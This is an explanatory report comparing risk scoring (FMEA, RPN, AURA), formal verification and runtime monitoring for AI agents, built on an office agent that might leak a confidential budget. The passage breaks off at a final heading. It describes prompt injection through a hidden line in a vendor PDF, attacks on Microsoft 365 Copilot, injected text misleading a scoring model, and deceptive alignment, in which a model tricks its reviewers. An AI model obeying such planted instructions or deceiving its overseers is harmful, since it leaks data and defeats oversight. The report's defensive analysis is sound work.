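# Risk scoring, formal verification and runtime monitoring of AI agents: what each can guarantee

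## Agents, failure modes and kinds of safety guarantee

An AI agent is a computer system in which a trained model, usually a large language model, chooses actions and carries them out through software tools or machinery. For example, an agent can send an email that a chatbot would only draft for a person to send. Engineers use three families of methods to try to keep agents from doing harm. Risk scoring combines judgements of how bad and how likely a failure is into a number or grade, which helps decide what to fix first or whether an action may run. Formal verification proves mathematically that a formal model of the system satisfies a stated property in every case the model covers. Runtime monitoring uses a second program to watch the running system and warn, block or intervene when it breaks a rule or is about to.

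These methods give different kinds of assurance, so a vendor that calls an agent "safe" could mean several things. The vendor may mean that its engineers ranked the known dangers and dealt with the worst, that the agent passed ten thousand tests, that some property of the agent has been formally proved, or that a filter checks its outgoing messages. Even if all four are true, the agent can still leak a document.

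### An office agent with four tools

Suppose a company gives an agent access to its shared drive and its mail. The agent has four tools, which let it read files, redact text (delete prices, names and other sensitive passages), summarise text and send emails. Each request to use a tool is a tool call. A separate classifier, a model trained on examples, labels every file on the drive as confidential or not.

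An employee asks the agent to send an outside vendor whatever the vendor needs to quote for a new warehouse. The agent finds a floor plan, a delivery schedule and a budget that includes the highest price the company will pay. The harm to prevent is the budget or its contents leaving the company.

This can happen in several ways. The classifier may label the budget as an ordinary file. The redaction tool may delete the total but leave the line items, which add up to it. The summariser may copy the figure into a new, unlabelled text. The agent may pick the wrong address. A PDF that the vendor supplied last month, now on the drive, may contain a line instructing the agent to attach the budget. Each is a failure mode, a specific way a component or step can go wrong.

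Products roughly like this are in wide use and have failed in roughly this way. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes one such failure in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads employees' emails and documents. In February 2026 Microsoft acknowledged that a code error had let Copilot summarise emails labelled confidential, despite policies meant to block this. The damage seems to have been limited. In ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft's spokesperson said that the emails were the user's own and that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see.

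### Why learned components are hard to assure

The classifier and the language model that picks the tool calls are learned components, which means their behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. The redaction tool and the summariser are probably learned components too. The mail server is ordinary code, which an engineer can check against its design document. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) point out in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* that traditional safety assessment relies on design documents and code, and so is poorly suited to learned components. For example, there is no written rule for how the classifier separates confidential files from the rest, only the examples it was trained on.

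Writing the missing rule afterwards may be difficult. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for machines with learned parts, calls this step the "specification bottleneck". Verification, testing and runtime checks all need a written property to check against, but actual safety requirements are scattered across regulations, procedures, incident reports and unspoken expectations. In the office, what counts as confidential depends on a policy document, several contracts and the finance director's unstated expectations.

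A second difficulty is that outputs vary. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, stresses that a language model generates its plans stochastically, so the same request can lead to different sequences of actions. The agent might redact the budget before summarising it on Monday but summarise it first on Tuesday, so approval of Monday's plan would not cover Tuesday's. Inspecting the model's internals currently does little to solve this problem. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) argues that the opacity of language models makes formal verification before deployment impractical, and that a monitor has to work from outputs and a few internal signals such as probabilities. That argument concerns the language model as a whole and does not rule out proofs about smaller networks or about the plans a model produces.

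Then there are inputs unlike the training data. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes four such departures, and all of them can reach the office classifier:

- Covariate shift: the inputs change while the right answers stay the same, as when a classifier trained on typed documents meets scanned invoices.
- Label shift: the proportions change. During a merger, perhaps a third of new files are confidential instead of a fiftieth.
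- Concept drift: the right answer itself changes, for instance when a new contract turns a public price list into a secret one.
- Adversarial shift: somebody chooses the inputs in order to cause an error.

Adversarial shift undermines the idea of a failure rate. A phrasing that fools the classifier in one random file out of a million looks negligible in testing, but an attacker who has found it will use it every time. Office assistants already attract attackers. John mentions a 2025 attack on Copilot that researchers called the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning that the victim doesn't have to click on anything. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) describes a later flaw that could have allowed theft of company data with one click.

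### Hazard, risk, specification, complete mediation

Safety engineers have a settled vocabulary for what can go wrong, much of which appears in the US Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012). A hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, which is an unintended event that results in death, injury, illness, loss of property or damage to the environment. Risk is the combination of a mishap's severity and its probability.

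In the office example, the hazard is that the agent holds confidential text while it has a tool that reaches outside the company. This condition can last all day without harming anyone. The mishap is the budget arriving in the vendor's inbox, and a failure mode, such as the wrong label, leads from the hazard to the mishap. Retraining the classifier makes one failure mode rarer, whereas restricting the email tool to internal addresses removes the hazard but also makes the agent useless for this task. The Department of Defense ranks removing a hazard by design above every other measure. It reserves the probability level "Eliminated" for hazards that are no longer present, so training and warnings cannot move a mishap to that level.

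The standard's vocabulary fits leaks a little awkwardly because it was written for weapons and vehicles. A leaked budget enters the severity scale mainly as a financial loss, and a loss of at least $1 million but under $10 million counts as "Critical", the second of four grades. The standard also treats mishaps as unintentional, which excludes theft, so it helps to borrow terms from computer security as well when describing deliberate attacks.

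A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. "Do not leak confidential files" is not precise enough. A better version is that whenever the agent sends an email to an outside address, the email contains no text from a file labelled confidential, unless the redaction tool processed that text first. Dantas and colleagues give the general form. An agent's plan is a finite sequence of actions $\pi = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, a safety property $\varphi$ is a formula in temporal logic (a notation for statements about the order of events), and $\pi \models \varphi$ means that the plan satisfies the property. The plan "read budget, summarise, send" violates the email rule. "Read budget, redact, summarise, send" satisfies it, even if the redaction tool misses the price, because the rule requires only that the tool processed the text, whether or not the redaction worked.

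The rule is also vague about whether a summary counts as text from the file. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, describes a system called ADEPT that tracked the classification of all the data used to create a file and gave the file the highest of those classifications. Under that policy, a summary of the budget is confidential too. A summary of forty harmless files and one budget would also be confidential, which may be more caution than the company wants.

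Saltzer and Schroeder also described complete mediation, on which any such rule depends. It means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. For an agent, this means that every action with an outside effect passes through the checker. If the office agent can save files to a folder that synchronises with the vendor's computers, the budget can reach the vendor without breaking the email rule. The Copilot error is a real case of incomplete mediation, because the software failed to apply the company's policy in two mail folders, Sent Items and Drafts. CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces a US government security control that requires the checker to run on every request, resist tampering and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. A large language model that reviews another model's emails would have trouble meeting the last requirement.

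### Four kinds of claim

If the company's engineers tell management that they have dealt with the danger of a leaked file, they could be making any of four claims.

The weakest kind of guarantee is a ranking of which failures deserve attention first. Failure mode and effects analysis, for example, lists the ways each part can fail and ranks them by risk priority number, the product of three ratings from 1 to 10. A ranking helps a team decide what to work on first, but it doesn't give the rate of leaks, and even the lowest-ranked failure can still happen.

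A statistical bound gives a rate, for example "at most 1% of such calls leak, with 95% confidence." The confidence level describes how reliable the method of inference from tests is, not the leak rate. Whether 1% is acceptable depends on the number of calls. An agent that makes 10,000 such calls a month could leak 100 times and stay within the bound.

A proof has no exceptions within its scope. It can establish, for example, that no modelled run sends an unredacted confidential file. Even very extensive testing cannot give this kind of guarantee, as *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows with a simple formula. If the inputs that violate a specification make up a share $\varepsilon$ of what the tester samples from, then $N$ independent random tests miss all of them with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. With one bad input in a thousand and a thousand tests, about 37% of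 such test campaigns would find no violations in a system that violates its specification. A proof rules out such violations, but only for the runs its model covers.

The fourth claim is an enforced rule: "the checker blocks such a call when it sees one." It doesn't cover what the agent will try to do. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the order of an agent's actions, and reports 100% conformance and no harm across several benchmarks. Those results apply only to the rules written for the system and the tasks chosen for testing. In the office, the checker can also make mistakes because it relies on a classifier. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the difficulty of applying a fixed rule, which needs a yes or a no, when the classifier gives only a probability that a file is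 sensitive. A high cut-off lets harmful calls through, and a low one blocks harmless calls.

### What to ask of a guarantee

A reader can assess any of these claims by asking which object it is about, which inputs it covers, what assumptions it depends on, and what happens if an assumption fails. For the office agent, the answers are roughly as follows.

| Claim | Object | Inputs | Assumption to worry about | If it fails |
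|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | The team's list of failure modes | Situations the team imagined | The list is complete | An unlisted failure gets no attention |
| Statistical bound | The version of the agent under test | Requests and files like those in the tests | Real work resembles the tests | The true rate may exceed 1%, with no visible sign |
| Proof | A mathematical model of the agent and its tools | Every run the model allows | The model matches the real software | The theorem stays true and the file leaves |
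| Enforced rule | Single tool calls | Calls that reach the checker | Mediation is complete and the labels are right | The call goes through |

It is easy to misjudge what a safety guarantee covers. Dantas and colleagues judge runtime monitoring to be the most mature way to enforce agent safety, but find that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. A company cares about whole tasks. For example, an agent can send two emails that each pass the monitor's check but together reveal the company's budget.

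Guarantees for learned components often cover a narrower set of inputs than their names suggest. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) observes that robustness certificates protect a model's predictions against bounded perturbations (small changes of limited size) and rarely connect to the natural drift of data over time. It also notes that calibrated confidence, where events given a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time, is known to degrade when the data shift. Even a small shift can cause a large loss of accuracy. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* includes a counterexample in which nothing limits how sharply the model's output reacts to its input, and an arbitrarily small movement of the inputs changes the risk by 1, which for an error rate is the difference between never wrong and always wrong.

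The most troublesome assumptions are unwritten. John explains that Copilot shows users only what they already have permission to see, but many employees have permission to see far more than anyone intended. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, told him that designers of permission systems relied on friction to deter curious people, and that agents don't get frustrated or tired. Zenity sells monitoring for agents, so Bargury has an interest in the point, but he still seems right that this protection depended on people's limited patience and stopped working when agents did the searching.

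Designers can partly choose what happens after an assumption fails. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend "fail-safe defaults", under which the system refuses access unless a rule explicitly permits it. A mistake in such a system tends to cause a refusal, which users quickly complain about. When the system permits everything except what a rule forbids, a mistake tends to let something through and may go unnoticed. For the office agent, designers must choose how the checker treats files that the classifier has not labelled yet. Employees will notice a crashed classifier if the checker treats those files as confidential, because requests will be refused, but they will see no sign of the crash if it treats them as ordinary.

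### When each method acts

Engineers do some of this work during design, before the agent handles any real files. They list and rank failure modes, estimate failure rates from tests, and prove properties of the classifier or of a fixed workflow. The results describe the system as it was then, and an update to the language model can make the test results obsolete.

Other checks run after the agent has proposed something. Dantas and colleagues separate checks on a complete plan from checks on each action just before it runs. A check on a complete plan can reject it before anything irreversible happens, but the agent must produce the whole plan first. Of the 38 studies in their survey, 15 apply checks before execution, and most of those require a finite workflow laid out in advance. An agent that decides what to do next after reading each file does not have such a workflow. Checks on single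 actions, which include risk scores for tool calls and monitors with fixed rules, can handle plans that change along the way, but they cannot cover actions that the agent has not yet generated. Eight of the studies apply checks during operation.

Six more examine the record after the task is over, too late to stop the email. Such an audit still has some value if the company notices the leak and can make the leaked information worthless. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a tactical plan, which commanders can replace if they know the enemy has seen it. A company can likewise replace a leaked password, but it can do little about a leaked medical file.

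## How failure mode and effects analysis assigns a risk score

A team that wants to rank the ways the office agent could leak a file will probably start with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, a guide for AI projects from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, traces the method to MIL-P-1629, a US military reliability procedure from 1949 that was revised in 1980. NASA's contractors used it on the Apollo programme, Ford introduced it to car making in the 1970s, and hospitals have used it since the early 1990s.

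Reliability engineers often add a criticality analysis, which ranks the failures by severity and probability, and call the whole procedure FMECA. For hardware, they can calculate the criticality of a failure mode from records:

$$C_m = \lambda \, \alpha \, \beta \, t$$

Here $\lambda$ is the part's failure rate, $\alpha$ is the share of its failures that take this form, $\beta$ is the probability that such a failure has the effect in question, and $t$ is the operating time. For example, one handbook of failure data attributes 55% of relay failures to the relay not tripping. If a relay fails once per million hours, and one in ten failures to trip starts a fire, then over 1,000 hours $C_m = 10^{-6} \times 0.55 \times 0.1 \times 1000 = 0.000055$, or about one fire per 18,000 relays, which someone could check by counting fires.

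The car industry's version of the method does not need such records, because the team uses its own judgment to rate severity, occurrence and detection. The team then multiplies the three ratings to get the risk priority number (RPN).

### Filling in the worksheet

The team takes the system one component at a time. Each row of its worksheet covers one failure mode and lists the component, the failure mode, its cause, its effect and the controls already in place. The team then rates how bad the effect is (severity), how often the failure happens (occurrence) and how likely the controls are to fail to catch it before it does harm (detection, where 10 is the worst). After calculating the RPN, the team chooses an action to reduce the risk, carries it out and rates the row again. Here are three example rows for the office agent, printed as columns, with invented ratings.

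| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | File classifier | Redaction tool | Language model that picks tool calls |
| Failure mode | Labels the budget as ordinary | Deletes the total but leaves the line items | Picks the wrong address |
| Cause | Few budgets among the training examples | Training examples in which only totals were secret | Two contacts with similar names |
| Effect | Vendor receives the whole budget | Vendor can add up the company's highest price | Another firm receives the floor plan |
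| Existing control | Monthly spot check of labels | Employee skims the redacted file | Mail server warns about new recipients |
| Severity | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Occurrence | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Detection | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| RPN | 288 | 240 | 60 |
| Action | Treat the whole finance folder as confidential | Delete every figure from a budget | Allow only the address in the vendor's contract |
| Ratings afterwards | 9, 2, 8 | 8, 2, 6 | 5, 1, 4 |
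| New RPN | 144 | 96 | 20 |

All three actions make a failure rarer but don't change its severity, because a leaked budget would still do as much damage. Whether 144 is low enough depends on the chosen cut-off. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, an analysis of a cancer treatment, Koh, Tan and colleagues (2025) used 125 because several earlier studies in radiation oncology had done so. They also mention a criticism that the number is arbitrary in that field. With the same cut-off, the office team would have more work to do on the classifier and could have ignored the wrong address from the start.

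### What the multiplication does

The ratings are ordinal, so they rank things but don't measure the distance between steps. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, give the example of a doctor who rates patients' improvement from 1 to 5, where a 4 is better than a 2 but not twice as good. In their own study of hospital antibiotics, an occurrence rating of 5 meant one failure every six months, and a 9 meant one every three or four days. Going from 5 to 9 therefore multiplies the RPN by 1.8 but the frequency by about fifty.

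The risk priority number (RPN) is the product of three ordinal ratings, for severity, occurrence and detection. It has no unit, and the order in which it ranks failures can depend on how the scales are numbered. A catastrophic failure rated 10 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 3 for detection has an RPN of 30. A minor failure rated 3, 4 and 5 has an RPN of 60, so the team would deal with it first. If the top step of the severity scale were numbered 30 instead of 10, the severities would stay in the same order, but the catastrophic failure would score 90 and come first. The two numberings are equally valid, because an ordinal scale specifies only the order of its steps.

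Bowles (2005), in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization*, calls the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective". Shebl and colleagues illustrate his objections with numbers. Only 120 of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as RPNs, and the three highest are 1,000, 900 and 810. Very different failures can share a score, since 24 combinations of ratings produce an RPN of 60. The effect of a one-point change in one rating also depends on the other two. A failure with a severity of 3 and other ratings of 8 and 8 scores 192, as does one with a severity of 8 and other ratings of 3 and 8. One more point of severity raises the first score to 256 but the second only to 216, so the same change adds more to the score of the less severe failure.

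The gaps are probably the least serious of these problems, because a ranking doesn't need evenly spaced numbers. Reversals like the one between 30 and 60 are more serious, and replacing multiplication with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other, doesn't prevent them. Such grids are common. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one from the UK's National Risk Register, which compares dangers as different as pandemics and cyber attacks.

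The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in 2008 that a risk matrix can place a smaller risk above a larger one. For example, suppose one row of a matrix covers probabilities from 1% to 10% a year, the next covers 10% to 50%, and a single column covers losses from $100,000 to $1 million. A leak with an 11% probability and a $110,000 loss falls in the higher row, with an expected loss of $12,100 a year. A leak with a 9% probability and a $900,000 loss falls in the lower row, although its expected loss is $81,000 a year.

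### How far raters agree

A better formula would still need ratings that don't depend much on who gives them. In 2009, Shebl, Franklin and Barber had two teams from the same English hospital trust separately analyse the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Westgard (2012) reports in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* that each team found about 50 failure modes, but only 17 appeared on both lists. One team's RPNs added up to 1,165 and the other's to 4,518, and the teams did not agree on the five worst failures. Two teams are a small sample, but much of their disagreement was about which failures to list, before they had rated any.

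Shebl and colleagues later compared the same teams' work with three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 9 were of types the teams had not listed, and 7 of those 9 were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. The teams also expected most failures to recur at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The unlisted omitted doses are stronger evidence against the teams than this difference in expected frequency, which is weak evidence because hospital staff don't report every incident and those who did had already seen how little harm resulted.

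Raters seem to have particular trouble scoring detection. Koh and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, on which 1 is perfect agreement and anything below 0.5 counts as low. For two stages of the treatment, three physicists agreed closely about detection, with values of 0.95 and 0.89. When they added the ratings of three radiation therapists, the values fell to 0.39 and 0.30. The physicists may have agreed because they had similar training and saw the same part of the work. If so, their agreement is only weak evidence that their scores were right.

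Discussion only partly resolves disagreement between raters. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy at a UK centre, individual ratings differed by more than 5 points on at least one scale for 17 of 34 failure modes, and the team then settled the scores in a meeting. In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026), nine physicists from different cancer centres in Ontario rated 63 failure modes. After discussion, they still disagreed more about detection than about severity or occurrence.

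The engineer who designed the office's monthly spot check might give the classifier row a detection rating of 3. The clerk assigned to do the check, who knows how often it gets skipped, might give the row a 9. The RPN is 108 with the engineer's rating and 324 with the clerk's, and only the second is above 125.

### Severity rules and action priority

The RPN can reasonably be defended as only a way to put work in order, since a rough order may be better than none. The discussion that produces the list also has some value. Shebl and colleagues criticise FMEA but consider it useful for helping people from several professions map and understand a process. But this defence doesn't justify cut-offs, or the claim that the classifier became twice as safe when its RPN fell from 288 to 144.

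Teams can also let severity override the score. Under the guidance that Rangel and colleagues followed for the traditional method, teams select the failures in the top quarter of RPNs and add any with a severity of 8 or more. The catastrophic failure with an RPN of 30 is therefore selected whatever its rank.

In 2019 two car industry bodies, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) and the German association VDA, replaced the RPN in their handbook with a look-up table that turns each combination of ratings into a high, medium or low action priority. Teams must act on a high priority, should act on a medium one and could act on a low one. Severity has the most influence on the priority and detection the least. The objection about units no longer applies because the ratings aren't multiplied, but the people who wrote the table still had to judge which combinations deserve action.

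Rangel and colleagues compared the two methods on their 63 failure modes, combining nine sets of ratings in three different ways. The severity-focused version used the lowest occurrence rating, the highest severity rating and the average detection rating.

| How they combined the ratings | Selected by RPN and severity rule | Selected by action priority |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all nine physicists | 24 | 8 |
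| Highest rating from any physicist | 30 | 38 |
| Severity-focused | 30 | 7 |

They conclude that action priority appeared less sensitive to variation in scoring, but these counts seem to show the opposite. The table did have practical advantages. The traditional method took more than twice as long, and adding or removing failure modes shifted the boundary of its top quarter, so a failure could gain or lose priority without any change in its own ratings. But in the severity-focused version, action priority did not select "Collision with a patient", which had a severity of 9. A team that relied on the table alone would only have to keep monitoring that failure.

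### What changes for a learned component

The relay calculation relied on counts of failed relays, but a company that trained its file classifier last spring has no comparable history. Touzet and colleagues describe the usual substitute, which is to ask experts for probabilities under a formal protocol, train them to make calibrated estimates and choose a diverse panel so that individual biases average out. This is better than an informal guess, but the experts don't have a record of past failures to work from either.

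Tests can measure how often some failures occur, but attackers make those rates unreliable by reusing inputs that work and learning from those that fail. Touzet and colleagues point out that a phisher whose first 100 attempts fail will use what those attempts revealed to design the next one, so a model that treats the attempts as independent will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach.

Another difficulty is that one cause can produce many failure modes. FMEA analysts usually consider one failure at a time, which makes more sense for relays in separate boxes than for an office agent that uses the same language model to redact files and to review the redactions. Suppose the redaction step misses a price in one file out of 100, and the review misses one in 100 such errors. If the two steps fail independently, a price gets through in one file out of 10,000. If the wording that causes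 the first miss always causes the second, a price gets through in one file out of 100. A worksheet with a separate row for each step would look the same in both cases.

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) describes how one defect led to most of the findings in a test of an early-stage auditing agent. The agent ran 220 times on synthetic company accounts, and the monitors produced 10,453 findings. Of these, 10,057 came from one monitor, which had detected that a component was reading every document as if it were an invoice.

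### Harm without a failed component

A confidential file can be leaked even when every component works as designed. Suppose the finance director marks a document confidential at noon, and the agent emails it to the vendor at two o'clock. The checker on outgoing email uses a copy of the labels that the company refreshes overnight, so it still has the old label. The director chose the right label, the checker correctly applied the one it had, and the mail server delivered the message. A team that asks how each component can fail could easily miss this. CSIRO's guide also warns that FMEA cannot detect complex system-level failures.

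System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) examines how a system is controlled instead of starting from its components. Analysts state which losses and hazards they want to prevent, then draw the system as nested loops in which controllers issue commands and receive feedback. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe case.

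In the office example, the checker is a controller and its command is to release an email. That command is unsafe if the label has changed since the last refresh, and late feedback could cause the checker to issue it anyway. The analysts would then require the checker to read the current label at the moment of sending. Touzet and colleagues give an example with a similar delay, in which an automated policy engine approves a disguised request for a laboratory protocol while the human override is late.

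STPA produces no score, so a team still has to decide which unsafe commands to deal with first. Analysts can also leave a control loop out of the diagram, just as an FMEA team can leave a failure mode out of the worksheet.

### FMEA in recent work on AI

Some researchers use AI to carry out FMEA. Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025) review this work in *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*. They report that language models speed up worksheet writing and suggest new failures, but rate severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently. They say that people need to validate the results, but this may not make the ratings much more consistent, given how far hospital staff disagreed.

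Boston and colleagues apply the method to a running agent instead of a design. They planned to rate each finding by severity, probability and exposure (how widely the failure spreads), with severity grades adapted from MIL-STD-882E. In the experiment they used severity alone, because a single synthetic test gave them no basis for rating the other two. This cut the number of findings for people to investigate from 10,453 to 243, but 220 of those came from stray system files that the simulator had wrongly counted as documents.

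The experiment also included 100 sets of accounts with a planted error, and the monitors' findings for these looked no different from their findings for clean accounts. Boston and colleagues deliberately chose a badly integrated agent, so a more mature system might do better. But a severity grade can only sort what the monitors find, so it could not reveal the planted errors they missed here.

Touzet and colleagues apply FMECA to deceptive alignment, in which an AI system appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. In their example, the component is the training process meant to align the system, and the cause of failure is that training rewards outputs that trick human reviewers. They rate severity as catastrophic, occurrence as "Low but non-zero" and detection as "Extremely Low". The usual scale gives higher ratings to failures that are harder to detect, so the detection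 rating would be near 10. They conclude that the extreme score justifies significant investment in measuring and reducing the risk.

The basis for the occurrence rating is unclear. Touzet and colleagues offer the row as an illustration and give no data or expert survey for it, and "non-zero" excludes only impossibility. The detection rating makes the occurrence rating even harder to justify. An engineer can often defend a low occurrence rating by pointing to years without an incident, but a failure that reviewers almost never notice would leave the same clean record whether it was rare or common. If severity and detection are both rated 10, the RPN is 100 with an occurrence rating of 1 and 200 with a rating of 2, so a one-point difference that nobody can currently measure determines whether the row exceeds a cut-off of 125. Even without the score, a catastrophic effect that is very hard to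 detect seems reason enough to study deceptive alignment.

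## Scoring the actions of an AI agent before they run

A team fills in a failure mode worksheet before an agent starts work, and people then decide what to do about each row. Several recent systems instead score each tool call while the agent is working and use the score to decide whether the call may run.

Suppose the office agent is about to send the vendor an email with the budget attached. Software intercepts the call and records its context, such as the recipient, the attachment and the employee's request. A rater, often a language model, scores the call on several dimensions of risk, and a formula combines the scores into one number. The software compares that number with thresholds to decide whether to send the email, ask the employee to confirm, pass the decision to someone more senior or block the call.

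*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists the factors a rater should consider: the type of action, the sensitivity of the data or system, any influence from untrusted text, gaps in the chain of delegation, and unusual behaviour such as an unfamiliar destination. Untrusted text is especially important for the office agent, because an email the employee wanted can look exactly like one prompted by a hidden line in the vendor's PDF.

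Some systems leave most of the scoring to a single model. *AgentTrust* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a language model that grades an action on data exposure, system impact, credential risk, scope creep and reversibility, then returns "allow", "warn", "block" or "review". The instructions contain no formula for combining the five grades, so the model decides how to combine them. The model also reads the content of the action, so a hidden instruction that misled the agent may reach the model too.

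Other systems convert a model's verdict into a number. In *SafeHarness* (2026), a model answers "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe", and the software converts these answers into risk scores of 0.15, 0.55 and 0.85. The conversion adds no information to the model's answer, so a score of 0.85 doesn't mean an 85% chance of harm.

### AURA's weighted average

Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, give the arithmetic for the whole procedure. AURA stands for Agent aUtonomy Risk Assessment. A language model picks out the relevant contexts, such as an untrusted website or an unverified user, and proposes dimensions of risk. It then gives each pairing of a context $c$ and a dimension $d$ a score $s_{c,d}$ between 0 and 1. People can review its choices. The action's raw score, gamma, is

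$$\gamma = \sum_{d} u_d \left( \sum_{c} p_{c|d} \, s_{c,d} \right)$$

where $u_d$ is the weight of a dimension and $p_{c|d}$ is the weight of a context within that dimension. The context weights for each dimension add up to 1. For example, suppose the email to the vendor scores 0.9 on privacy because the recipient is outside the company, and 0.3 because it is late in the evening. If these contexts have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the email's privacy rating is 0.78.

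Dividing by the total weight of the dimensions puts every action on a scale from 0 to 100:

$$\gamma_{\text{norm}} = 100 \times \frac{\gamma}{\sum_d u_d}$$

Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest sample thresholds. The system approves actions that score below 30, applies safeguards to those from 30 to 60, and passes those above 60 to a person. Elsewhere in the paper, a default control blocks actions that score 60 or more, so an action scoring 65 could either wait for a person or be blocked, depending on which part of the design a company adopts.

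In the sample case, an agent that fills in forms and creates accounts on websites is about to submit personal data to an untrusted site for a user whose identity nobody has verified. The action scores 0.80 for consent, 0.72 for autonomy and 0.55 for reversibility, and 0.58 overall, or 58 out of 100. This puts it in the middle band, so the agent pauses, asks the user which email address to use and verifies the user's identity before submitting the form. A score of 60 would have sent the decision to a person with authority to review it.

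The paper includes this sample case but no test of accuracy. It lists benefits such as fewer unintended registrations under the heading "Observed Value", but does not report how many registrations the agent attempted or how often the score was wrong.

### What an average hides

Satta Chiris and Mishra compared 11 frameworks for AI governance and found that the most common dimensions were accountability, transparency, fairness, privacy and human oversight. Suppose a company weights these five equally, and the rater gives the email with the budget 1.0 for privacy and 0.1 for each of the others. The average is $(1.0 + 4 \times 0.1)/5 = 0.28$, so the score is 28 and the system approves the email. The leak received the highest possible risk rating for privacy, but the low ratings for the other four dimensions offset it in the average.

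The table shows how other rules would treat the same email.

| Rule | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Five dimensions with equal weights | 28 | Approve |
| Seven more dimensions, each with a rating of 0.1 | 17.5 | Approve |
| Privacy has three times the weight of each other dimension | 49 | Apply safeguards |
| Privacy has five times the weight of each other dimension | 60 | Pass to a person |
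| Any single rating above 0.8 goes to a person | 1.0 | Pass to a person |

Adding dimensions here makes the leak easier to miss, because the assessment looks more thorough. One weighting that Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest has a similar effect. It gives universal dimensions 50% of the weight, industry dimensions 40% and action-specific dimensions 10%. A danger specific to one action can then add at most 10 points to the score, which is not enough on its own to move the action out of the approval band.

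AURA also calculates a variance, which measures how unevenly the risk is spread:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_d u_d} \sum_{c,d} w_{c,d} \, (s_{c,d} - \bar{s})^2$$

Here $w_{c,d}$ is the combined weight of a context and dimension, and $\bar{s}$ is the average score. The "concentration coefficient", $200\sigma$, puts the standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 100. The leaked budget has a variance of about 0.13 and a concentration of 72. For a low score with a high variance, Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend a targeted review of the outliers, which is the right response here. But they don't say how high the variance must be to trigger a review, and their sample bands approve everything below 30. The variance fixes the problem only if the company chooses a cut-off and lets it override approval.

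That cut-off would be hard to choose. With the seven extra dimensions, the leak's concentration falls from 72 to 50. An action rated 0.5 on half its dimensions and 0 on the rest also has a concentration of 50, with a score of 25, although none of its ratings is severe. The variance shows that the ratings differ, but a company mainly needs to know whether any of them is very high.

A veto on any single dimension answers that question directly, and AURA's design could include one because its fixed rules usually override other safeguards. *ClawSentry* (2026) describes a security monitor with a similar rule. If a highly dangerous tool acts on a credential or system target, the monitor rates the action as critical before calculating any combined score. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also recommends applying fixed checks before scores. The checks enforce rules that allow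 no exceptions, such as a ban on sending personal data outside without explicit approval. The score is used only to decide whether an otherwise permitted action needs extra approval or logging.

Vetoes cause false alarms. If a rater wrongly gives a harmless action a very high rating on any one dimension 2% of the time, and these errors are independent, a veto stops about 10% of harmless actions when there are five dimensions and 21% when there are twelve. A veto also can't correct a rating that is too low. If the file classifier labels the budget as ordinary, so the rater gives the email 0.1 for privacy, the email passes every rule in the table.

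Averaging over an action's possible outcomes can also hide risk. If an action leaks a file in one run out of 100, its average harm may look negligible. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, sample several possible outputs for each proposed action, estimate the harm of each, and average the estimates, giving more weight to the worst. They compare this average with what remains of the task's risk budget, so a risky first email reduces the risk allowed for a second.

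Unlike AURA, their method comes with measurements. With Llama3-70B, it reduced the success rate of direct prompt injection, where the attacker's instructions are in the prompt itself, from 87.75% to 43.5%. For indirect injection, which hides instructions in material the agent retrieves, the rate fell from 45.5% to 13.95%. These are large improvements, but many attacks still succeeded. Sampling also limits what the method can detect, because ten samples would miss an outcome with a 1% probability about nine times out of ten.

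### Scores for the whole agent

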